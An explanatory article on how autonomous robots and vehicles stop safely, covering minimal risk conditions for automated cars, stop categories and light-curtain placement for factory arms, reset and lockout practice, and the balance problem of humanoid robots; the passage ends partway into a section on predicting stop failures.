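# How autonomous robots and vehicles stop safely: safe states, handover to people, and lockout

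## What stopping safely means for a robot

Autonomous robots and vehicles sense their surroundings, choose actions in software, and carry them out with motors, steering and brakes. They include factory arms, humanoid robots, driverless shuttles, self-driving cars and drones. Each of them eventually has to interrupt its task because a sensor fails, a person presses a button, a radio link drops or a software check blocks the next movement. Safety engineers study how the machine then reaches a state of acceptably low danger, and what must happen before it moves again.

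After a robot's software blocks a movement, the robot still has its momentum, and it may have a load in its gripper, people within reach, or traffic behind it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, point out that the robot's body and surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so a target can be out of date before the arm gets there. A badly timed stop can leave the robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue, which they say may also happen after a failed attempt.

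No single kind of stop suits every machine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety engineering for robots that act in the physical world, notes that halting at once may suit a stationary arm but can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, a platform carrying a person, or a gripper holding something hot or fragile. The physical result of a stop command, and therefore its safety, depends on the machine's state when the command arrives.

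### The basic terms

A safe state is a condition of the machine and its surroundings in which the remaining risk is acceptable, and which can last for as long as necessary. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), known as IEC 61508, defines a safe state as the state of the equipment once it has achieved safety, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Other IEC standards, for process plants and for motor drives, use nearly the same definition, as Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* shows. These definitions do not require zero risk. The new UN rules for automated cars similarly require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no "unreasonable" risk, according to UN News (2026).

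For robots, the note IEC attached to its definition of a safe state matters more than the definition itself. According to the note, equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states on the way from danger to the final one. Some safe states also exist only while something keeps controlling the equipment, for a short time or indefinitely. A hovering drone and a robot standing on two legs are both in this kind of state.

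The safe-state transition is the move from normal operation to the safe state. It carries its own risks, such as another driver running into the back of a braking car. Fallback is the preplanned behaviour that takes the machine through this transition.

Road vehicles have a more specific vocabulary. The British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body, publishes one for automated vehicles, and in its April 2023 edition BSI (2023) defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a human driver or the automated driving system brings a vehicle when a trip cannot continue. The purpose is to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets the vehicle there. BSI uses "fallback" a little more broadly than the general sense above: the word covers whatever keeps the full driving task going once the automation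 has ceased to operate, and that can include a human driver who takes the wheel and simply drives on. (BSI has since issued a sixth edition, to match the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024.)

BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), the term's online entry, shows that the definition took a few years to settle. In January 2020, the minimal risk condition was defined as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision, with no mention of stopping. By June, it was a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition no longer required the risk to be minimised, although the term kept the word "minimal".

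The UN's term is "mitigated risk condition", which is arguably more accurate. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the expected end state as a fully stopped vehicle with the parking brake on and possibly the hazard lights flashing. How the vehicle gets there may vary with the situation and with what the system can still do. The regulation is not yet in force. Under the notice the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July 2026, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

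### Why the car drives on and the shuttle halts

BSI illustrates its definition with two vehicles. A car that develops a minor sensor fault on a motorway may move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures the distance to things ahead, might stop immediately.

Speed accounts for part of the difference. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At a moderate deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a car doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h) needs ten seconds and 150 metres to stop, while a shuttle doing 5 metres per second (18 km/h) needs less than two seconds and about four metres. Each half-second of computing before braking begins adds another 15 metres for the car and 2.5 for the shuttle. The shuttle can therefore stop almost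 immediately, while the car must either keep driving for about ten seconds as it slows or brake much harder and risk being hit from behind.

The rest of the difference comes from the fault. The car has only a minor sensor fault, so it can presumably still perceive enough to change lanes. The shuttle has lost much of its forward view and would be driving partly blind if it kept going.

General rules don't capture this well. BSI's *Enabling safe adoption of automated vehicles through best practice* notes that existing regulations and standards propose slowing down and stopping safely after a failure, without covering the variety of situations that vehicles meet on real roads. To fill the gap, BSI (2025) drew up a guide that has designers weigh two things together: the risk of the manoeuvre, and the risk at the place where the vehicle ends up. In simplified form:

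total risk = M + r × t

Here M is the risk of the manoeuvre, r is the risk per minute of standing at the chosen place, and t is the number of minutes until somebody moves the vehicle. Pulling over is better than stopping in the lane when the increase in M is smaller than the reduction in r multiplied by t. In a live motorway lane r is high, so a car that can reach the shoulder should go there. A worse fault raises M, and past some point stopping in the lane becomes the better choice. That is why BSI treats the nature of the trigger as key to the choice.

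The sum also depends on how long help takes to reach the vehicle. If a designer assumed ten minutes and the operator takes an hour, t is six times as large, and a stop judged acceptable in the design may not be acceptable in practice.

BSI's vocabulary defines a "place of relative safety" as one that puts an effective clearance between the vehicle or its occupants and the surrounding hazards. A side road, a lay-by or a hard shoulder might qualify. A minimal risk manoeuvre should aim for such a place "if possible", which leaves room for argument, including over whether a stop in a live lane counts as a minimal risk condition at all. The first part of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, covers the simplest ones, the straight stop and the in-lane stop, which don't involve moving to a safer place.

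### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A fail-safe machine is safe when it is off, so losing power for any reason removes the danger. An everyday example is an electric lawnmower whose blade stops when the user lets go of the handle.

A fail-operational machine must keep working after a fault to be safe. The brakes of an ordinary car are an example, because it would be dangerous for them to shut down at the first sign of a fault. Designers split the hydraulics into two circuits so that if one leaks, the other can still slow the car.

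Whether a robot is safe to switch off can change in the middle of a job. An arm bolted to the floor is fairly safe to switch off when its gripper is empty, but if it is holding a pan of hot oil, something has to keep the pan level. This may be why the fail-safe idea transfers so poorly to complicated machines. IEC left the idea out of IEC 61508, reasoning that it helps when the ways of failing are well defined and the system is fairly simple, whereas the standard has to cover systems of every complexity.

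Designers have to plan in advance for a robot to stay operational when something goes wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that balance, load support, braking and the transition to a minimum-risk condition run on the robot itself, so that they keep working if it loses its network or a cloud service. The survey also recommends reserving power and cooling for these functions, and checking before each task that the robot has the resources both to finish and to recover safely. A robot with just enough battery to complete a lift would fail that check and should not begin.

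### What starts the stop

An action may be denied, escalated or interrupted, and these differ in how much time they leave and in who decides next.

Denial happens in software. Before the robot acts, a check compares the proposed action with the system's current health, the people nearby, the robot's permissions and whether a fallback is available. The survey gives four possible results: allow, restrict, deny or escalate. The check might restrict the robot to a lower speed near a person, and deny a movement altogether after a safety-relevant sensor fails. A denial often leaves time to choose another action, since the refused movement has not begun, but it doesn't determine what that action should be. A robot holding a full tray, for example, still has to put it somewhere. The choice could be made by the planning software that proposed the refused action, a simpler backup routine, or a person.

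Escalation means sending the decision to a person or a higher authority and waiting for the answer. This settles who decides next, but not when the answer will come or what the machine does in the meantime. The survey seems right that people are good at handling ambiguity, authorisation and high-consequence choices that allow time to think, but are too slow to respond to many contacts, losses of balance and collisions. Even when there is time, handing control to a person is not always right. *Defining safe system response to changes*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, notes that handing control back to an operator is the safest response to some changes but may be unsafe for others. Its entry for "practical guidance" on telling them apart says only "To be determined".

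A fault, a stop button or a lost link can interrupt a robot, and may leave no time for a person to decide what to do. Automatic protection must detect the hazard and respond before it becomes unrecoverable, so the first response has to come from something already on board, such as a brake, a collision reflex or a prepared fallback. BSI gives the example of a remotely operated vehicle that starts its minimal risk manoeuvre when the communication link falls below a minimum quality. Who decides what happens next depends on the cause. Someone who presses a stop button is on the spot and usually knows why, but a lost link cuts off the person who would have decided.

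BSI's road-vehicle guide, *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles*, also covers human requests, which were among the additions in its second version. It still does not cover manoeuvres commanded by an outside authority, such as a police order to pull over.

### From trigger to release

A safe stop has four stages: the trigger, the transition to a safe state, the holding of that state, and the release. For road vehicles, BSI groups the first three under the term "minimal risk event". Release, the return to operation, needs separate treatment because a machine that has stopped safely can still do harm when it restarts.

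Safety at the trigger stage depends on how early the machine detects the problem and how it behaves while the diagnosis is uncertain. According to the survey, a machine should not continue high-risk work unchanged merely because its software has not yet classified the fault.

For the transition, and for what follows it, designers have a fairly short menu:

- Stop now, by braking hard or cutting the power (factory standards distinguish three categories of stop, according to when the power goes off).
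- Slow down, and carry on with less speed, less force or a smaller workspace.
- Finish to a safe intermediate point, for instance by setting down the object in the gripper.
- Wait in a stable position until the obstacle clears or an answer arrives.
- Move to a better place, such as a hard shoulder, or simply back away from a person.
- Hand over control, or the decision, to a person in the vehicle or at a remote desk.
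- Lock out some or all functions until an authorised person or check releases them.

Most machines use several of these in sequence. Handover is the easiest to mistake for complete. A person who takes over needs to know the current state, the hazard, the task in progress, the system's limits, the available actions and the time remaining. The survey adds that the system should record whether that person assumed control, because otherwise the machine and the person may each be waiting for the other to act. Handover also differs from remote assistance, in which someone at a distance gives advice or approval to a vehicle that still drives itself. BSI excludes driving, fallback and urgent safety interventions from remote assistance, so a vehicle that has only remote assistance needs its own way of stopping.

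To hold a safe state, a vehicle or robot must keep its brakes on, its lights lit, or, if it is a standing robot, its balance. The surroundings may also get worse. Reporting rules can miss this stage. In a comment on the UN regulation, *ADS* (2026), from the engineering society SAE, notes that manufacturers must report when a vehicle needs to reach the mitigated risk condition and fails. They do not have to report a vehicle that reached it in an unsafe location, and the regulation does not define an unsafe location.

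A lockout keeps the machine from resuming some or all functions until an authorised person or check clears it. A lockout that takes effect partway through the transition to a safe state can disable the functions that were making the machine safe. A controlled lockout takes effect only with or after that transition, and it leaves the brakes, balance, lights and communications working.

The survey sets two conditions for resuming: the problem has gone, and a person or system with the authority to do so has renewed the permission to act. One condition can be met without the other. For example, a sensor may recover by itself before anyone has checked under the wheels, or an operator may press "resume" without knowing that the fault is still there. The survey also recommends limiting automatic retries, since repeated attempts add contact, wear and delay.

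## A factory robot arm: cutting power, controlled stops and lockout

A fixed factory arm is the easiest of these machines to stop, because it stands on a solid floor and has no traffic behind it. For example, an arm might lift metal castings off a conveyor and load them into a machine tool. A fence closes off three sides of its cell. The fourth side, where workers bring in parts, has a light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams between two posts. A worker notices a casting lying crooked on the conveyor and steps through the beams to straighten it while the arm is swinging another casting across the cell.

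When a worker breaks the beams of a light curtain, it triggers a stop. The curtain's position largely determines whether the arm comes to rest before the worker reaches it.

### Where the light curtain stands

Designers have long placed light curtains with a simple formula:

S = K × T + C

S is the distance between the curtain and the nearest point where the arm could hurt someone. K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the time from when a person breaks a beam until the dangerous movement ends, and C allows for how far a hand can get past the curtain before the beams detect it. For walking, K is 1,600 mm per second. If T is 0.3 seconds, the worker covers 1,600 × 0.3 = 480 mm in that time, so the curtain must be at least 480 mm plus C from the danger.

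ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the standard ISO 13855, keeps this logic but breaks up C. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current version:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

DDS is a single quantity, the distance a body part can reach over, through or under the curtain before the curtain reacts. It is roughly what engineers used to call C, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. Z covers factors specific to the installation, such as measurement error and brakes that lose strength. To choose K, the designer starts with 2,000 mm per second, the speed of a reaching hand, and may switch to walking speed only if the resulting S is above 500 mm. Even then, S can't be less than 500 mm. In this cell, 2,000 × 0.3 is already 600 mm, so the designer may use walking speed, which puts the curtain at 480 mm plus DDS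 and Z, or at 500 mm if DDS and Z add up to less than 20 mm.

The stopping time T includes both the response time of the safety electronics and the braking, and a designer who measures it must use the longest of ten measurements. Each extra tenth of a second means the light curtain must be placed another 160 mm away. A gentler stop takes longer and so needs more floor space, which gives factories a reason to prefer abrupt stops.

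The formula is based on walking and reaching speeds. ISO leaves out running, jumping and falling, and someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the same 0.3 seconds. A correctly placed curtain protects a worker who absent-mindedly steps in, but it may not protect one who trips.

### Three ways to stop the arm

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories that differ in when the motors lose power. The timing affects the arm's path, the wear on its brakes and how soon it can work again.

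In a category 0 stop, the controller immediately cuts power to the motors and the joint brakes close. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint brakes as fast as it can, independently of the others, so the arm may leave its programmed path. A manual from the robot maker ABB describes a version in which the motors also act as generators to help brake the arm. This gives the shortest stopping time and distance, but it puts heavy stress on the mechanics and leaves the arm in an unplanned position. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that it also wears the joint brakes, and advises against this kind of stop unless it is unavoidable. Its advantage is that it needs very little of the system to be working. Universal Robots uses it when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the control system has failed.

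Cutting power does not brake a robot arm, because an unpowered motor coasts. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* notes that a machine may need separate safety brakes where weight or another outside force acts on it. Gravity always pulls on an outstretched arm holding a casting, so the brakes must stop the arm and then hold it up.

In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power while they slow the arm down and lose it once the arm is at rest. The arm stays on its programmed path, so the casting passes only through space that the designer has already checked for obstacles. ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes a controller that removes the power after about one second and uses category 1 by default when a safety device stops the robot in automatic mode. The example cell probably uses a category 1 stop too. However, this kind of stop depends on the motors and their control still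 working.

In a category 2 stop, the motors slow the arm and then stay on. They hold it in place with their torque, as Rockwell Automation's *Stopping Sequences* describes. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator, calls this a monitored standstill. Sensors monitor the protected space, and movement there triggers an immediate stop. The robot can resume work sooner and its switches wear less. However, only the live motors, rather than a closed brake, keep the arm from moving.

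The designer has to decide separately what the gripper does in each kind of stop, because the stop categories don't specify what happens to the load. A gripper held shut by a spring will keep its grip without power, but a magnet may not.

### Protective, emergency and normal stops

The worker triggered a protective stop by walking through the light curtain. This kind of stop is automatic, whereas an emergency stop requires someone to press the red button.

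ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, requires the button to work at all times and to override every other function without impairing protective ones. The machine must also be designed so that nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing the button. That seems right, since a frightened worker can't be expected to work out where a casting will land. The standard leaves that to the designer, who must choose the deceleration, stop category and shutdown sequence so that the stop creates no additional hazards. It exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, which could matter for robots that cannot lose power safely.

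The arm may brake the same way in both cases. On the controllers described in ABB's *Robot stopping functions*, either kind of stop can be category 0 or category 1. Emergency stops have traditionally been limited to those two categories, and iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition of ISO 13850, lists no others. A powered hold would leave the motors live after someone had called for an emergency stop.

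The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, sets different default reliability levels for the emergency stop and the protective stop. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the emergency stop needs performance level c and the protective stop needs the stricter level d, on a scale from a to e that grades how dependably a control system carries out a safety function. The protective stop needs the higher level because it has to work every time someone walks in, whereas the emergency stop button helps only if a person notices the danger and can reach it. Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop is a backup and must never replace the safeguards.

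The revision also introduced a safety function for a "normal stop", used at the end of a shift, for example. It must bring the robot to rest safely, such as without dropping the load. It is partly meant to break the habit of using the emergency stop as an off switch. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the revised standard that covers the robot itself, gives each of the three stops its own clause. On 7 September 2026 the European Commission listed the revised standards in the EU's Official Journal, so a manufacturer who follows them is now legally presumed to meet the machinery safety requirements they cover.

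### From the stop to the restart

The arm has stopped, and the worker is straightening the casting. The light curtain is clear again because it detects people crossing it, not people standing behind it. If clear beams alone could restart the arm, it would start with the worker still inside.

OSHA's manual describes an accident in which a service worker was cleaning the reflector of a light sensor while the robot system was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor again signaled, correctly, that nothing blocked its beam. The robot then resumed its programmed path and struck the worker.

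To prevent this, designers make the stop latch, meaning that it stays in force after its cause has gone. Restarting the arm then takes two separate actions, a reset and then a start. *Manual reset function*, a standard clause that a user posted on an engineering forum, requires the reset to have its own manually operated device and to take a deliberate action. The reset must work only if all the safeguards are working, and it must not set anything in motion by itself. The red emergency stop button also latches. It stays down after someone presses it, and while it is down, start commands have no effect on the operations it stopped. Releasing it resets the emergency stop, but the arm stays still until someone gives a separate start command.

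A reset also lets a person check the cell, provided the button is in the right place. Under the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, designers work out how far someone inside could reach over, through, around or under the safeguards towards the reset control, and place it beyond that reach. The worker in the example has to walk out, look back into the cell and press reset before starting the arm. If the arm left its path during the stop, somebody may also have to move it back to that path before the program can continue.

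A colleague could still press reset while the worker is out of sight behind the machine tool, so ISO requires further measures against an unexpected reset or restart for any space that a whole person can enter. The standard for safety gates also changed in 2024. Drives and Controls' *New edition of ISO 14119* reports that, where machinery could start unexpectedly, walk-in gates now need a manual reset or a device that detects people inside, along with suitable means of escape and emergency release.

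Some cells restart without anyone pressing a button. OSHA allows a robot in a monitored standstill to resume automatically if the system can assure that nobody is in the space. This is reasonable when sensors cover the whole floor. In the example cell, the light curtain covers only the doorway, so a person has to check that nobody is inside.

### Locking out the energy

All of this depends on control circuits, which don't give enough protection to someone reaching inside the machine. ISO notes that an emergency stop doesn't count as protection against unexpected start-up. For maintenance, US workplace rules require a procedure called lockout/tagout. The worker disconnects the machine from its energy supply, padlocks the disconnecting switch with a tag that identifies who is working, releases or restrains any stored energy, and then tries the controls to confirm that nothing moves. The padlock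 stays on until the work is finished.

OSHA describes another accident of the kind the padlock is meant to prevent. While a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot, a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch and the arm struck the worker's hand. The possible causes OSHA lists include missing or improper lockout/tagout, a badly placed switch, and a robot that moved as soon as its power came on.

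Energy can remain in a machine after the supply is off. OSHA mentions capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders. An arm stopped in a raised position also stores energy, because it will fall if somebody releases its brakes. The US Office of Environment, Safety, and Health's *OSH Technical Reference* (1993) called for a way to control the release of stored energy and a way to shut off the power from outside the robot's reach.

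Workplaces differ over when the procedure applies. Microsoft's robot safety rules require lockout/tagout for anyone entering a robot cell for servicing, housekeeping or clearing a jam. Under those rules, the worker in the example should have locked out the robot before walking in to straighten the casting, regardless of what the light curtain did. OSHA names time pressure as a source of accidents, and workers are likely to feel it when a thirty-second job requires a padlock.

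Some tasks need the power on, such as programming a new movement or tracking down a fault. The robot must then be in manual mode, where it moves no faster than 250 mm per second and only while the worker holds a three-position switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the worker lets go or squeezes harder, since a startled person might do either.

### What a lockout should leave working

A lockout on a factory arm has to leave more than the brakes working. According to ISO 13850, an emergency stop must not impair functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people, and any magnetic chucks may have to keep running, because they hold metal parts in place and would release them if the stop cut their power. Microsoft requires that a person inside a cell can easily unlock the safeguard, with or without power.

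Latching the stop is fairly easy on a fixed arm, because the latch blocks new start commands without interfering with braking already under way. Lockout/tagout, by contrast, isolates the supply that a magnet or vacuum gripper might need to hold its load, so the load has to be set down before the padlock goes on.

### When the stopped arm is the hazard

An arm at rest with its brakes on can still hurt someone, though this is unlikely if the space around it is empty.

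Suppose instead that the worker's forearm was between the casting and the machine tool when the robot stopped. According to Techman Robot's *Safety Manual*, the brakes lock every joint after an emergency stop to keep the arm from sagging under gravity. Here they also hold the casting against the worker's forearm. ISO 10218 distinguishes contact that traps a person from contact that pushes them aside, and it sets limits on force and pressure for robots that work close to people. The arm in this example is not that kind of robot, and its designer relied on the fence and the curtain to prevent any contact. OSHA describes an accident in which that approach failed. A worker entered a cell during automatic operation, and the robot pinned the worker between its back end and a post.

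A load can also fly off during a hard stop or fall after the arm has stopped. The separation distance cannot be relied on to protect people from either hazard, because ISO 13855 does not cover ejected objects or falls due to gravity.

A manufacturing trial provides some evidence that stops create hazards. *Handling change during operation*, by Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues, is part of the University of York's guidance and describes a demonstrator called RECOLL, in which a robot and people shared a workspace. The team measured and tracked points of interest while the robot worked under deliberately conservative safety rules. When something unexpected happened, the robot went into an error state and suspended all movement. The most dangerous situations the team observed came during and after these emergency states, most of which followed harmless interactions or entries into the shared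 space.

The team distinguished two kinds of error state. In the first, the operator could fix the problem and confirm the fix, and the robot carried on with its next action. In the second, somebody had to reset the whole cell and restart the cycle. The results seem to confirm that a full reset is more dangerous, because the robot may have stopped while holding a load in an area where a person could be standing.

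This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The guidance gives no robot model, number of runs or count of hazards, and it says the rules were so restrictive that the hazards could not harm an operator. It does support the point that more cautious rules cause more stops from false alarms, each of which leaves an arm in an unplanned position and brings a person over to sort it out. Fogliazza and colleagues conclude that limiting access is probably the most important measure, which would prevent many of the stops.

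Mobile robots add a further problem, because they can stop in a bad place. Under Microsoft's rules, they must not block emergency exits, fire alarms or extinguishers. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a hazard analysis from Amazon Robotics, starts with a warehouse robot whose basic safety logic has only two outputs, "nominal" and "E-stop". The hazards include a robot that misidentifies an object and stays stopped with nobody near, and one that starts moving again with a person still 0.8 metres away, because its perception software's confidence has recovered.

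Negri proposes intermediate responses, including limiting the robot to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. Slowing down reduces the separation needed, as the arithmetic behind ISO 13855 shows. A robot that takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, for example, stops from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds and travels 200 mm. A person walking towards it covers 480 mm in that time, so the two need 680 mm between them before any allowances. At 0.5 metres per second, they need 395 mm. Negri's design is still in development, and its performance figures are targets.

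Schrick, Hinckeldeyn and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view with a delivery robot that they operated in public in Germany. In *A microservice based control architecture for mobile robots in safety-critical applications*, they argue that emergency braking alone is not enough in such changeable surroundings. Their requirements include a "gentle stop" that the robot can make at any moment, even after a major failure, and a dedicated error mode for each kind of fault.

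### Freeing a trapped person

When an arm clamps someone, the usual remedy is to let people move it by hand. The 2025 robot standard has a clause on movement without drive power, and Techman Robot's manual gives instructions for it. Releasing a joint's brake lets gravity move that joint, so rescuers need to know which way the arm will go and may have to support the arm and its load before releasing the brake. This takes time, and the person stays trapped until someone who knows how to do it arrives.

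It is faster for the arm to release the person itself. Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that stopping an arm by locking its brakes risks clamping and injuring people. They gave a seven-joint Franka research arm a set of reflexes, drawing on a taxonomy by Vorndamme and colleagues (2025). The arm can freeze in place, yield in the direction of the push, or retract its joints to relieve the measured forces. It can pull its hand back 9 cm without tilting it, so that it doesn't spill or drop what it is holding. It can also go limp, with its motors supporting only its own weight.

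The researchers tested the limp reflex by driving the arm into a rigid surface 30 times at 0.09 to 0.26 metres per second. The reflex triggered when the contact force passed 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5 kg bag, and the arm relieved the force in 0.12 seconds on average. That is much faster than waiting for someone to release the brakes. Fast switching between behaviours was important to the design. A widely used open-source control framework took about 210 milliseconds to switch, while theirs took about 0.01 milliseconds.

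The reflex did not reduce the first peak of force, because the arm's inertia determines the force for the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of an impact and no controller can react in time to lower it. Only a lower speed before contact or a lighter arm can reduce that peak, which is presumably why reflexes suit small arms better than one moving castings at speed. The tests used a rigid surface instead of a person, and the contact trials included only the limp reflex.

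Reflexes have their own hazards. An arm that retracts from one person may back into another, and an arm that goes limp while holding a casting will sink unless the controller knows the casting's weight. Reflexes also need powered motors, so they must act before a category 0 stop cuts the power and the brakes lock.

Restarting the arm also needs care. In Škerlj and Haddadin's system, a person starts the recovery by pushing on the arm with more than 10 newtons, and the arm can return to work once the hazard has cleared. This is convenient in a laboratory, but someone struggling to get free could easily push that hard by accident, so factory operators would probably still want a separate reset button outside the arm's reach.

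## A humanoid robot that falls if its power is cut

A humanoid robot falls over when it loses power. Its motors keep it upright by correcting its balance many times a second, and without them the legs give way. A factory arm has brakes that hold it up when the power is cut, but a humanoid with brakes on every joint would still topple if they locked in mid-stride.

The usual machine safety standards assume that every machine is fail-passive, meaning safe when nothing drives it. A walking robot falls if its power is cut, so its safe state is to stand still and balanced, with its motors and controller running. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens, calls this mismatch the fail-passive gap.

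### A safe state that has to be held

A standing robot behaves like an upside-down pendulum. In the simplest model, with all the weight at height h above the ankles, a small lean grows on a timescale of √(h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.7 metres, the timescale is 0.27 seconds, and an uncorrected lean of 1 degree becomes about 10 degrees in 0.8 seconds.

China's first national standards for humanoids, which apply from 1 April 2027, give an idea of how much has to keep working. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a robot must update its data on its joints and posture at least 200 times a second and recompute its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds. The control loop in each joint should run every millisecond. A drafter told the newspaper that a humanoid can barely move below 200 updates a second.

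Standing also drains the battery. Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid from the US company Agility Robotics, runs for 90 minutes on a charge, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. It would probably last longer standing still, but if nobody came, it would eventually have to sit down or fall.

Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 metres tall. If it toppled like a stiff rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, and it could strike anyone within 1.8 metres. It would probably buckle at the knees and fall less far, but its weight alone could seriously injure someone underneath.

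### Stopping in mid-step

Even with full power, a walking robot can't always stop at once. When both feet are on the ground, it has a wide base and can slow down by pushing against the floor with either leg. But in the middle of a step it is standing on the sole of one foot, and its body is usually still moving forward over that foot.

Whether it can stop there depends on the capture point, which is the spot where the robot would have to put its foot in order to come to rest. In the pendulum model, this spot lies ahead of the robot's centre of mass by

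v × √(h/g)

where v is the forward speed. For a centre of mass 0.7 metres up, that is 13 cm at 0.5 metres per second and 27 cm at 1 metre per second. If the capture point is under the sole, the robot can stop without another step. If it is beyond the toes, as it probably is at the higher speed, the robot has to finish the step and put its foot down near that point.

The stopping time therefore depends on when in the stride the command arrives, and it is longest when the robot is on one foot. Ding and colleagues conclude that designers should use this longest time to calculate how far away people must stay.

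Braking harder helps only up to a point. A humanoid that brakes too hard can throw itself further off balance than its next step can correct, and fall.

### The Siemens test cell

Ding and colleagues built a small production cell around a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. The robot picks up a one-inch cube, carries it along a conveyor and puts it down. The conveyor encloses most of the 3 by 1.5 metre space, and a light curtain guards the side that workers can reach.

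When someone interrupts a light beam or presses the emergency stop, the signal goes to a safety controller, an industrial computer designed and certified for safety decisions. The controller sends the robot a stop command by radio using the PROFIsafe protocol, which adds sequence numbers, checksums and a time limit to each message so that the receiver can detect if one is late, lost or damaged. Engineers know how to certify every step up to the point where the robot receives the command.

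The robot's onboard computer then passes the command to the software that controls walking and balance. The computer has no safety rating, and the manufacturer's balancing software has no established failure rate. The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles, but the researchers left the scanner out of their safety argument for a similar reason.

They compared the cell with a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, in which two monitored contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) cut the power. The contactors contribute 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The whole reference chain, including the button and the controller, has a rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 15,500 years of continuous operation. In the humanoid cell, the radio link and balancing software replace the contactors. The failure rates in a chain add up, so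 without rates for the link and the software the total is unknown, even if the light curtain and safety controller are nearly perfect.

The standing halt's stop category isn't obvious. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken it to category 1, but the power stays on for as long as the robot stands, which seems closer to category 2. If so, it falls outside the two categories traditionally used for emergency stops, even though this cell's red button triggers the same powered halt as the light curtain.

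The stop latches until a worker acknowledges it on a control panel. The latch has to block the task without interfering with the robot's balance, which makes it a controlled lockout. The robot may still be holding the cube, or have half let go of it, so someone should check before it resumes. For repairs, a worker would have to sit the robot down or hang it from a frame before padlocking its power supply.

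### How much space the stop needs

The response time is the sum of several delays. In the worst case, the light curtain takes 11 milliseconds, the input module 10, the safety controller 40, the radio 39 and the robot's receiving software 20. The robot then takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill. The worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it in the uncertified part.

At walking speed, the ISO 13855 formula then puts the light curtain at least this far from the robot:

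1.6 m/s × 1.1 s = 1.76 m

The formula then adds an allowance for reaching past the beams. In the older version, which Ding and colleagues use, this allowance is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30 millimetres, the allowance is 128 millimetres and the total is about 1.9 metres. The factory arm needed only 0.48 metres before allowances.

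This is a lot of space for a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. If the open side is one of the long ones, every point in the cell is within 1.5 metres of it. The curtain would have to stand outside the cell, by at least 26 cm if the robot never left the back edge and by the full 1.76 metres if it could walk up to the opening. If the open side is a short one, the curtain could stand at the opening only if the robot stayed in the 1.24 metres furthest from it. The study mentions an offset for the curtain but does not give its size.

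The distance may need to be larger still. The 1.1-second figure holds only if the radio message gets through. If it doesn't, the robot stops only when a watchdog timer runs out, after up to 192 milliseconds, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds and the distance to just over 2 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the person. Even at 0.5 metres per second, the top speed that the Chinese standards recommend near people, it could cover another 55 cm in 1.1 seconds. The formula also leaves out falls, and a toppling G1 could reach more than a metre.

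Ding and colleagues tested link failure by switching off the radio access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its network cable and halting the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. If the trials were independent, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 22%. The slowest trial also took longer than the 1.1 seconds used for the separation distance. The researchers planned 20 to 30 trials of each test in which someone breaks the light curtain or presses the button while the robot is walking, picking up the cube or putting it down. They have left the reliability and stopping-distance results to a later study.

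### Predicting whether a stop will work

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens tried to predict when a stop would fail, using a neural network. They used the same model of robot for a similar conveyor task.

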